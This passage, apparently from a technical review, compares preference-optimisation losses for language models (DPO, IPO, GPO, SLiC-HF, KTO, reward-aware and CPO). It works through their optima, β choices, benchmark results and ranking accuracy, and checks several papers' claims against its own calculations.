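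The second dataset is meant to show that DPO eliminates a response that never wins, while IPO does so only as β shrinks. As printed, it contains two labels, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. Neither label involves C, so both losses depend only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Both are lowest when h = 0 between A and B, which a uniform reference policy already satisfies. Training on these two labels therefore can't produce the reported difference. The preprint lists the same pairs.

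The most likely explanation is a misprint. The text describes two observed preferences and an unobserved pair, A and C. This would fit "A beats B, B beats C", but DPO would then eliminate B as well as C, and the paper describes only one disturbed probability. Adding "B beats C" to the printed pairs would fit better. DPO would then remove C at any β, while IPO would leave C with e^(−1/(2β)) times the probability of either A or B, a ratio of 61% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 0.1. The paper's claim is correct for such data, although the printed dataset does not demonstrate it.

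The published version adds an experiment with four responses, A, B, C and D. A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 75% of the time, so these three form a cycle. D beats each of the others 75% of the time. The paper reports that at β = 0.1 IPO favours D but DPO favours A, and attributes the DPO result to A's near-certain win over B.

The calculation does not support this if all pairs are equally common. The table shows IPO's score, the log-odds score of ΨPO, and the Bradley-Terry rewards that minimise the logistic loss, which are also DPO's implicit rewards.

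| Response | Win rate | Average log-odds | Fitted reward, relative to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.85 |
| C | 0.44 | −0.27 | −1.11 |
| B | 0.38 | −1.15 | −1.37 |

D comes first by all three measures. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the exact optimum gives D a probability of 0.78 under IPO and more than 0.999 under DPO.

Changing μ does not resolve the conflict. When both responses in each pair come independently from the same μ, each response's predicted win rate against μ equals its actual win rate at the minimum of the logistic loss. The predicted win rate rises with the fitted reward, so ordering responses by reward gives the same ranking as ordering them by win rate. DPO's implicit rewards and IPO's scores are therefore highest for the same response, for any μ.

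Unfinished training doesn't explain the result well either, because the first gradient step already favours D. The reported result could occur if the data compared A with B far more often than any other pair, since DPO's optimum would then put A slightly ahead while IPO's would keep D very slightly ahead. The paper does not describe such sampling. The paper's explanation may also fit the log-odds objective better than the DPO loss. If A beat B 99.9% of the time, A would have the highest average log-odds, but D would still have the highest fitted reward. The Bradley-Terry model fails in this case, and ΨPO with log-odds is no longer the same as DPO.

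The largest experiment uses 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 equally preferred responses. The correct policy is uniform, like the reference. Each response appears in only two comparisons on average, so chance should leave about 230 responses with only losses, 230 with only wins and 135 with no comparisons. DPO pushed some probabilities as low as e^(−57) and stayed far from uniform even at larger β. IPO also failed at small β but came close to uniform as β increased. In a smaller version with 100 responses, both methods approached the correct policy as comparisons accumulated, and IPO needed a fraction of the data that DPO did.

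This is good evidence that β has more effect in IPO than in DPO. It is weaker evidence that IPO learns preferences better, because the right answer is the reference policy itself, so a method that ignored the data would get a perfect score.

### IPO and DPO on language models

Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work. The argument for bounded preferences remains influential, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats it to support an IPO-based training method. But the most careful comparison of the two losses finds little difference in quality.

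In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained models with eight direct preference losses. They started from the same SFT models and tuned β and the learning rate separately for each loss. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. They trained the chat models on about 61,000 pairs and used language models to judge the responses. The mathematics tests used problems with checkable answers.

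| Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 3-billion-parameter Llama, win rate | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat), 3-billion-parameter Llama, win rate adjusted for length | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| ArenaHard (harder chat prompts), 8-billion-parameter Llama, win rate | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter Qwen, mean success | 30.2% | 30.0% |
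| Six mathematics benchmarks, 14-billion-parameter Qwen, mean success | 32.8% | 32.3% |

The largest gap is 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has an uncertainty of about 0.8 points. IPO also had the best length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of the eight methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but DPO was slightly ahead on the larger mathematics model, so neither loss is consistently better.

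The best settings suggest why. On all three chat models, IPO did best at β = 0.001, which sets a target margin of 500 and allows the odds between two responses to change by a factor of up to e^1000. That limit is too high to offer practical protection. The policies also probably didn't reach such margins in one pass over the data at the small learning rates used. On the mathematics tasks, the best targets were lower, at 10 for the smaller model and 100 for the larger one.

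When a pair's margin is far below IPO's target, IPO behaves much like DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best β for DPO was 0.003. If training has raised a pair's margin to 50, DPO's gradient still has 93% of its initial strength, and IPO's has 90%. The first version of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* reports more generally that, as β approaches zero, the gradients of popular reference-based losses point in the same direction. The overfitting argument concerns the policy that DPO would reach if training continued indefinitely, but these models stopped training after a single pass.

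## What changes when a different loss is put on the same pairs?

DPO and IPO both reduce a preference pair to one number, its margin over the reference h, and then apply a function to it. DPO applies a logistic curve and IPO a parabola. Tang and colleagues showed that many other functions would do. Their framework, generalised preference optimisation (GPO), has one direct preference loss for each suitable function f:

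L_f(π) = the average of f(βh) over the preference pairs.

### Predicting the winner is a classification problem

The functions come from statistics, because fitting a reward model is a form of binary classification. The input is a pair of responses, and the label is +1 if the labeler chose the first and −1 if the second. A classifier outputs a number whose sign is its prediction. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of wrong predictions, because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. Statisticians therefore minimise a smoother function f(z), where z is the output times the label, positive for a right prediction and negative for a wrong one. In RLHF, z is the reward difference r(y_w) − r(y_l). Replacing r with the policy's implicit reward turns z into βh and the classifier's loss into a direct preference loss.

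A classifier could in principle use any function of the two responses. Tang and colleagues attribute the restriction to a difference of rewards to RLHF's objective rather than to the Bradley-Terry model, because maximising a single score already assumes that responses can be ranked. The choice of f is separate from that assumption.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described DPO as logistic regression and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration, an earlier direct method) as almost a support vector machine. GPO extends the comparison to six loss functions. The last two columns below give the value of βh that minimises the average loss on a single pair with many labels, when 80% of the labels favour one response and when all of them do.

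| Loss | f(z) | Existing method | Size of f''(0)/f'(0) | Best βh, 80% agree | Best βh, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 1/2 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC, with a reference added | 0 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none listed | 1 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Truncated quadratic | [max(0, 1 − z)]² | none listed | 1 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
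| Savage (not convex) | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none listed | 1/2 | 1.39 | infinite |

Tang and colleagues present GPO as a family of convex functions, but the recipe also works for the Savage loss, which is concave when z is below −0.69.

GPO's β equals twice IPO's τ, because the squared loss in the table is lowest at h = 1/β, while Azar and colleagues' IPO loss is lowest at 1/(2τ). A coefficient of 0.1 therefore gives a target margin of 10 in GPO and 5 in IPO. The factor of two comes from the labels, which are +1 and −1 in classification but were 1 and 0 in the original IPO derivation. On GPO's scale, the best-fitting reward is twice the win rate plus a constant (Tang and colleagues omit the factor of two), and doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

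### SLiC with and without a reference policy

The hinge loss in the table differs from the SLiC that its developers published. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the hinge to the policy's own log-probability gap δ, with no reference policy in the formula:

max(0, m − δ) − λ log π(y_target).

The margin m was 1 in the experiments. The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on a good response. It keeps the model near its starting point without keeping a second, frozen copy in memory.

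Suppose the initial model already favours the preferred response by δ = 3. The SLiC hinge loss on this pair is then zero. If δ = −20 instead, the loss reaches zero only after the policy has increased the gap by 21. When the hinge loss includes a reference, with β = 1, it reaches zero after an increase of 1 in both cases. Liu and colleagues introduced the version with a reference and found that it performed about as well as DPO's logistic loss. They dropped the fine-tuning term because it did not significantly improve their final results.

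On summarization, human raters preferred the output of a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to that of Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time, although the SLiC-HF summaries were somewhat longer. For this comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained on samples that they drew from their own fine-tuned model and ranked with a separate model. When they trained directly on the human comparisons, most of which were between other models' summaries, the outputs kept getting longer and training did not converge.

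### What the shared theorem covers

Tang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that each direct loss has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted by the same f. The proof requires neither convexity nor the Bradley-Terry model.

The theorem still allows the direct losses to have different optima on the same pairs. On a pair with 80% agreement and β = 1, the DPO optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the majority's choice over the other response by 4, the hinge optimum by 2.7 and the squared-loss optimum by 1.8. The hinge loss also discards the strength of a preference, since its optimum is the same for a majority of 51% as for one of 99%.

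GPO does impose one condition, f'(0) < 0, so that the loss falls as h rises from zero and training that starts from the reference policy moves towards the preferred response. Suppose a fraction p of people, more than half, prefer y to y'. If f is convex, the condition also ensures that the best prediction favours y, a property statisticians call Bayes consistency. The average loss on this pair is p · f(z) + (1 − p) · f(−z), and its slope at z = 0 is (2p − 1) · f'(0), which is negative. Since the average loss is convex, its minimum is to the right of zero. The Savage loss is also Bayes consistent, because its best z is the log-odds of p, as for the logistic loss.

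The guarantee assumes that the classifier can assign any number to any pair. A difference of rewards is less flexible and cannot match every majority in a cycle of preferences, whatever the loss. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the guarantee still roughly holds when preferences are close to Bradley-Terry, but they leave a precise statement to later work.

### Near the reference policy, most of the losses act like IPO

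Early in training, while βh is still close to zero, a second-order expansion approximates any smooth f:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f'(0) · βh + ½ f''(0) · β²h².

The linear term favours a larger margin on every recorded pair. Tang and colleagues call it the preference term. The quadratic term is a penalty on h², lowest when the policy gives the two responses the same relative probabilities as the reference does. Completing the square shows that, up to constants, the sum equals

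(c · βh − 1)², where c = |f''(0)/f'(0)|.

Near a margin of zero, a loss f behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by c, where c = f''(0)/|f'(0)|. The logistic loss has f'(0) = −1/2 and f''(0) = 1/4, so c is 1/2. The Savage loss has derivatives of −1/4 and 1/8, which give the same c. The derivatives are −2 and 2 for the squared loss and −1 and 1 for the exponential loss, so c is 1 for both. DPO uses the logistic loss, so with β = 0.1 it starts out like GPO's squared loss with β = 0.05, which is minimized at a margin of 20.

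The hinge loss is a straight line around zero, so its c is 0. Nothing restrains it until βh reaches 1.

The ratio c gives only a rough way to convert β from one loss to another. Based on c, the exponential loss should need the same β as the squared loss, but in Tang and colleagues' synthetic test it did best at a β about ten times as large, as did the logistic loss. The policy had evidently moved beyond the region where the expansion is accurate.

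At the very small β that worked best in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments, the linear term dominates. That term is the same for every loss apart from a constant factor, so the choice of f hardly matters, but the quadratic penalty also has little effect.

The penalty averages h² over pairs drawn from the data distribution μ, so it differs from RLHF's KL penalty even when it is strong. If both responses came from the current policy instead, its gradient would equal that of KL(π, π_ref), up to a constant factor. Tang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the penalty under μ has local minima far from the reference, so reducing it can leave the KL divergence high.

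### Why some losses keep pushing and others stop

The losses differ more as the policy moves further from the reference policy. The force on a pair is proportional to −f'(βh). When βh reaches 2, this force is 24% of its initial value for the logistic loss, 14% for the exponential loss and 10% for the Savage loss. It is zero for the hinge and truncated quadratic losses. For the squared loss, it is as strong as it was initially but acts in the opposite direction, reducing h.

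If all labels favour one response, the exponential and Savage losses let the margin grow without limit, as DPO's logistic loss does, but the growth slows sharply. If plain gradient descent could adjust h directly, a logistic loss would need about 140 times as many steps to go from βh = 5 to βh = 10 as to go from 0 to 5. Optimisers such as Adam need fewer steps.

Tang and colleagues tested all six losses on Azar and colleagues' three-response problem, in which A beats B and C, and B beats C, with a uniform reference. At β = 1, policies trained with the exponential and Savage losses ended up always choosing A, as with DPO, while the other three losses kept A's probability closer to the reference. The formulas give A a final probability of 0.56 under the squared loss. Under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, it is 0.67, the point where the margins of A over B and B over C both reach 1.

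For the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, however, always choosing A is also an optimum, since both losses are zero whenever each margin is at least 1. They limit the policy only because training starts at the reference and stops at the first point with zero loss. If a run started elsewhere or overshot, these losses would not pull the policy back. Among the six, only the squared loss penalizes too large a margin on a pair with unanimous labels.

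When labels for a pair are not unanimous, as is usual in real data, all six losses have a balance point. Their handling of pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label matters more. At βh = −5, the logistic loss pushes with twice its initial force, the squared and truncated quadratic losses with six times, and the exponential loss with 148 times. A few mislabeled pairs can therefore dominate training with the exponential loss. The Savage loss pushes with only 5% of its initial force, which is why statisticians consider it robust to outliers. But it pushes just as weakly on correctly labeled pairs that the policy gets badly wrong.

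### What other frameworks generalise

GPO changes only DPO's loss function. Other frameworks change the target, the penalty, the kind of label or the objective itself.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the target for the policy's implicit gap, βh, to the gap between a separate reward model's scores for the two responses. The loss measures the distance between the two gaps, either as a squared difference or by converting each gap into a preference probability with a sigmoid and taking the KL divergence between the probabilities. With the KL divergence, an infinite target gap gives DPO, which treats every label as certain, and a target equal to the log-odds of 0.9 gives conservative DPO for labels that are right 90% of the time. With the squared difference, a constant target of 1/2 gives IPO.

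The framework also allows more than two responses per prompt, and responses sampled from the policy during training. With a squared distance and responses sampled this way, it reproduces RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF. In this framework, direct losses and reinforcement learning differ mainly in where the responses come from and what supplies the target.

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split DPO into three parts: the penalty for leaving the reference, the model of human choice, and the loss. They start from the theory of proper losses, which a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability. They assume only one thing about human choice, that the probability of choosing y over y' is an increasing function F of the difference z in their utilities. F(z) and F(−z) may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that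 a person declines to choose.

Their main theorem is that any strictly increasing F can be combined with any strictly monotone loss, because some proper loss always connects the two. Developers can therefore justify a loss without the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss need not be convex, so the Savage loss qualifies. But if every strictly monotone loss is compatible with every such account of human choice, an account of human choice cannot help developers choose between these losses.

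The theorem excludes IPO's squared loss, because that loss rises again when the margin passes its target. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a defect, and in classification it is one, because the loss penalises a prediction for being too clearly right. Azar and colleagues introduced it on purpose, to keep the policy near the reference. A classifier has no reference to stay close to, so we can't decide whether this feature is desirable from the analogy with classification that produces all of these losses. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, with more than two responses, the KL divergence is the only penalty of the kind they consider that treats each response separately.

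#### KTO and human-aware losses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response, and borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Write a(y) for log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. A good response has the value

σ(β(a(y) − z₀)),

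and a bad response has the value σ(β(z₀ − a(y))). Training maximises the average value, with optional weights for the two kinds of label. The reference point z₀ is KL(π, π_ref), so a response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio has risen by more than the policy's average. Sampling from the policy to measure z₀ would be slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and treats the estimate as a constant when computing gradients.

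As with the Savage loss, KTO's gradient shrinks as β(a − z₀) moves away from zero in either direction. At 5 or −5, an example has under 3% of the maximum effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabeled examples, but acknowledge that it may also keep KTO from learning hard examples that it should learn.

They also argue that KTO handles disagreement better. When people are divided and the reference strongly favours the minority's choice, DPO's optimal policy can still favour that choice, whereas a KTO update always raises the relative probability of the majority's choice. This comparison is uneven because it sets DPO's final policy against the direction of KTO's updates, and DPO's first update also raises that probability. The real difference is that DPO stops raising it at a point that depends on how divided people are, whereas KTO has no such point. If a fraction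 p of a response's labels are good and the rest are bad, with equal weights, its average KTO value is (2p − 1) · σ(β(a − z₀)) plus a constant. When a majority of the labels are good, however slim, this value keeps rising with a.

KTO belongs to a class that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses. Each takes log(π/π_ref) as the reward, subtracts a reference point, and applies a non-decreasing function. DPO qualifies, with the rejected response as its reference point, and so does the clipped loss used in PPO. SLiC-HF does not, because it depends on the policy even when the policy and the reference are identical. In their tests, the human-aware losses did at least as well as the others at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. They concede that both groups are too diverse for this result to show that the definition itself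 matters.

#### Two names that mislead

*Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) uses "unified" differently, to mean combining human preferences with goals that the developer sets, such as reading level or low toxicity. The method keeps an existing preference loss, usually KTO's, and adds a supervised term that gives exponentially more weight to responses that score high on the developer's goals. It does not explain how the different preference losses are related.

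*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, January 2026), a survey, creates a more serious confusion. It defines "ΨPO" as the average of a convex function Ψ of βh and credits Azar and colleagues, but the formula is GPO's. Azar and colleagues' Ψ is a non-decreasing function of preference probabilities in an objective to be maximised, whereas GPO's f is a function of margins in a loss to be minimised, and must slope downwards at zero. DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the log-odds in Azar and colleagues' notation, and f to −log σ in GPO's.

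The two frameworks correspond on a single pair. If a fraction q of people prefer the first response, the logistic loss is minimized when βh equals the log-odds of q, and the squared loss when βh equals 2q − 1. These are the Ψ functions of DPO and IPO, apart from the constants 2 and −1 in the second. For a whole dataset, the frameworks match exactly only under the conditions in the previous section, which are the Bradley-Terry model for DPO and independent draws from μ for IPO.

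| Framework | What varies | What stays fixed | Methods covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΨPO | the function of preference probabilities | KL penalty towards π_ref | IPO; RLHF and DPO if Bradley-Terry holds |
| GPO (Tang and colleagues) | the function of βh | KL penalty, π_ref, one margin per pair | DPO, IPO, SLiC with a reference |
| Reward-aware preference optimisation (Sun and colleagues) | target gap, distance, number and source of responses | implicit reward measured against π_ref | DPO, conservative DPO, IPO, RLOO and others |
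| Proper losses (Zhou and colleagues) | penalty, model of human choice, monotone loss | regularised reward maximisation | DPO and many variants, but not IPO's full squared loss |
| Human-aware losses (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | value function, reference point, paired or single labels | log-ratio to π_ref as the reward | DPO, KTO, PPO's clipped loss |
| Unified Preference Optimization (Badrinath and colleagues) | the developer's additional goals | the chosen preference loss | extensions of KTO, DPO and similar losses |

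### What a unification buys

A proof about the shared form f(βh) covers every loss in the family, and the ratio c gives developers a first guess at β when they switch losses. Gaps in a catalogue of these losses also suggest new methods, such as the three losses in GPO's table that had no counterpart for language models.

None of this implies that one loss will perform better than another. Tang and colleagues found similar peak performance for all six losses after tuning β. Zhou and colleagues compared their own loss with the exponential loss in a toy experiment, and theirs won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons at three settings.

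Some changes of loss make a measurable difference. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on pairs labeled by a 340-billion-parameter reward model and used the same model to judge the results, so the preferences behind the judgments were known exactly. They tuned each method separately and measured how often its responses beat those of the initial SFT model.

| Loss, on fixed pairs | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
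|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO (a variant without a reference policy) | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Reward-aware, KL distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Reward-aware, squared distance | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |

The two reward-aware losses differ only in their distance measure, and the KL version scores about six points higher than the squared version at both model sizes. The smaller model's figures are averages over three runs, with uncertainties of one to three points, while the larger model's come from a single run per method. This result does not contradict the near-tie between DPO and IPO, because the squared version's target varies from pair to pair, unlike IPO's.

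KTO's poor showing contradicts the results of its developers, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found that it matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO, with the same preference data. Replacing KTO's sigmoid with the logarithm of a sigmoid, as in DPO, lowered its score to 42.5%, so the shape of the function accounted for much of its lead over DPO.

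Differences in label noise may explain the reversal. Ethayarajh and colleagues used datasets with noisy and sometimes contradictory feedback, where it can help to ignore examples that are implausible under the policy. Sun and colleagues used a single reward model to supply every label and score the outcome, so no label was wrong. In that case, a loss that ignores difficult examples discards useful information. Neither team varied only the amount of noise, which would test this explanation directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no human-aware loss is best everywhere and that the choice should depend on the setting.

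## What does the learned policy inherit from the reference policy?

For any two responses, the optimal policy satisfies

δ = δ_ref + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)] / β.

Here δ and δ_ref are the log-probability gaps between the better and worse responses under the optimal policy and the reference policy. The comparisons determine only the second term, the reward difference divided by β. The first term, δ_ref, carries over unchanged into the trained policy, including any tendency to favour worse responses. If the reference favours the worse response, training therefore reverses that order only when the second term is larger than the size of the reference's gap.

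### The better response can stay less likely

In the three-response example, where A has the highest reward and C the lowest, the reference ranks every pair in the wrong order.

| Pair, better response first | Reward difference | δ_ref | δ at β = 2 | δ at β = 1 | δ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | −1.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 1 | −0.69 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| A and C | 2 | −1.79 | −0.79 | 0.21 | 2.21 |

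At β = 1, the optimal policy corrects two of the three pairs but still generates B more often than A, even though its implicit rewards reflect exactly how much better A is. A becomes more likely than B only when β is below 1/1.10, or about 0.91.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the shift in terms of the fraction p of people who prefer y_w. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the shift is log [p/(1 − p)] / β. At β = 0.1, the gap moves by 4.1 if 60% of people prefer y_w, by 13.9 if 80% do and by 29.4 if 95% do.

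Differences in length can outweigh these shifts. If a model typically gives each token a probability of 0.5, then 50 extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by about 35. A preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one can therefore remain less likely, even if 95% of people prefer it.

### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which a policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They found that four open chat models of about 7 billion parameters ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset correctly. They also used the raters' votes and the reference models' probabilities to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve. This accuracy depends on β, but the median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%.

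Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total log-probability, so scores below 50% do not mean that the models favour bad answers. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length, accuracy rose to 53% or 54%. The gap between the models' accuracy and the ideal figure also has more than one cause. The ideal figure assumes that a model is trained on the same comparisons used to test it, but one of the models, Zephyr, was trained on a different dataset, UltraFeedback.

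Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment by testing models on their own training pairs. They used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. In a Pythia run, they tracked how the model ranked 1,000 training pairs. By the time validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings. The loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

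Chen and colleagues prove that a pair's ranking becomes correct exactly when its DPO loss falls to −log σ(−βδ_ref), where δ_ref is the reference policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. If the reference ranks the pair wrongly, this is the point where training has closed the reference's gap between the two responses. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 (log 2) because the policy starts as a copy of the reference.

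| Reference's gap δ_ref | Loss at which the ranking turns right, β = 0.1 | The same at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| −10 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| −30 | 0.049 | 0.554 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.474 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO struggles to fix even mild ranking errors. This is fair at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability 30 lower than the rejected one, the error is mild, at only 0.1 per token in a 300-token response. But by the time the policy ranks the pair correctly, the gradient weight has fallen to 9% of its initial value. At β = 0.01, the policy must close the same gap, but the weight at that point is still 85% of its initial value.

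Chen and colleagues show that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy favors the dispreferred response by more than IPO's target margin.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how β affects both kinds of accuracy. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and kept the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss. The table shows how often the better response in a held-out pair had the higher implicit reward, and how often it had the higher probability under the policy.

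| β | Implicit reward, Mistral | Implicit reward, Tulu 2 | Policy, Mistral | Policy, Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 77.3% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 77.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 75.0% | 70.4% | 68.0% |

The implicit reward is about equally accurate at every β, so the models learn roughly the same amount about which response is better. The policy's own accuracy rises by about 20 points as β falls from 0.1 to 0.005, because a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference's ranking.

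Higher ranking accuracy does not guarantee better writing. Both policies ranked pairs most accurately at β = 0.005, but at that value Mistral had its lowest benchmark score and Tulu 2 degenerated. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern during a single DPO run, using GPT-4 to compare 500 of the model's responses with a baseline's. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability acquired in pretraining.

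Ranking accuracy is also measured on pairs of fixed texts, often written by other models, and the trained policy may be unlikely to produce either text in a pair. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality, but it is useful for detecting what a policy has inherited from its reference.

### Scoring the shift from the reference

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines implicit-reward accuracy, calling it contextual preference accuracy (CPA). CPA is the probability that, for a random pair of responses judged by a random person, the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, compared with the reference. Unchanged odds count as half, so the reference always scores 0.5.

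Suppose the three pairs in the example are equally common. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the better response 73%, 73% and 88% of the time. At every β, the optimal policy raises the odds of the better response in every pair, so its CPA is 0.78, the highest possible given how often people disagree. At β = 2, the policy reaches this maximum even though it ranks all three pairs wrongly.

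Wills and colleagues connect CPA to the DPO loss through a standard result about logistic loss:

best possible CPA − CPA ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

The excess loss is the difference between the policy's loss and the lowest loss any preference predictor could reach. Suppose that on each pair, 80% of people prefer the same response. The best possible CPA is then 0.80 and the lowest possible loss is 0.500. A policy with a loss of 0.505 must have a CPA of at least 0.70. To guarantee a CPA of 0.79, the excess loss must be at most 0.00005. The bound is loose, but it implies that minimizing the loss also maximizes CPA.

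No such bound can hold for ranking accuracy, since the exact minimizer of the DPO loss at β = 2 gets every ranking in the example wrong. Wills and colleagues also do not treat CPA as a measure of quality. A policy can raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one while making both less likely, and the lost probability may go to worse responses.

### Does equivalence with RLHF require correct rankings?

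Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from inherited rankings. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every recorded pair satisfies

δ_ref > −[r(y_w) − r(y_l)] / β.

This is the condition for the RLHF optimum to rank the pair correctly. If it fails, they argue, the wrong ranking in RLHF results from a trade-off between reward and divergence, while DPO instead optimizes for an advantage relative to the reference. DPO can then get stuck in what they call the undesirable solution space, where δ_ref < δ < 0. Policies there improve on the reference but still rank the rejected response higher.

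Yang and colleagues treat the data differently in the two halves of their proof, which is in Appendix D. To show that the condition is sufficient, they use the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so each response in a pair wins some of the time. To show that it is necessary, they score each pair with a single label, with y_w as the winner. They then move the policy slightly further towards y_w than the RLHF optimum, find that the DPO loss falls, and conclude that the two methods have different optima.

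The pair A and B at β = 1 violates the condition, because δ_ref is −1.10 and the reward difference is 1. The RLHF optimum has a margin of h = 1, which leaves B slightly more probable than A. Raising the margin to 1.2 would make A more probable.

| Labels for the pair | DPO loss at h = 1 | DPO loss at h = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A always wins | 0.313 | 0.263 |
| A wins 73% of the time, B 27% | 0.582 | 0.586 |

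If the label always favors A, the loss falls as the policy makes A more likely than B. If the labels instead follow the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the loss rises as A overtakes B, so DPO's optimum also leaves B more likely than A.

The one-sided calculation gives the same decrease in loss whether or not the reference already ranks the pair correctly. It would therefore also prove that the methods differ when the condition holds, which contradicts the first half of the theorem.

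With a single label per pair, neither the DPO loss nor the reward model's loss has a finite minimiser. The proof compares the methods on different information, since RLHF gets the true reward and DPO gets the one-sided label. Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues uses the same data for both. It requires a finite minimiser but places no condition on how the reference policy ranks responses.

The theorem therefore does not show that equivalence depends on correct rankings. But Yang and colleagues are right that the optimum shared by DPO and RLHF can rank pairs wrongly, so switching from DPO to RLHF with the same reference and β would not remove the problem. Developers would need a smaller β, another reference or a different objective.

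#### How common the problem is

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of training pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference policy's gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20.

This second figure implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the winner 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are probably on another scale, which makes the correction look too small, so 45.5% is in effect the share of pairs on which the reference prefers the loser. If 80% of people preferred each winner, the shift would be 13.9. Assuming the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the pairs would then violate the condition, which is still a large share.

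#### Changing the objective

Yang and colleagues' remedy does not depend on the disputed theorem. Their constrained preference optimisation (CPO) adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a large average gap δ on the recorded pairs. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted:

−log σ(βh − m), where m = γ · [1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)].

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the extra term. A large enough γ makes the optimum rank every recorded pair correctly. But the formula is difficult to apply literally to whole responses. If a 200-token response has a typical token probability of 0.5, then 1/π_ref is about 10^60. At γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, no realistic amount of training could produce a margin that large, and the gradient from every pair would stay at full strength. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities.

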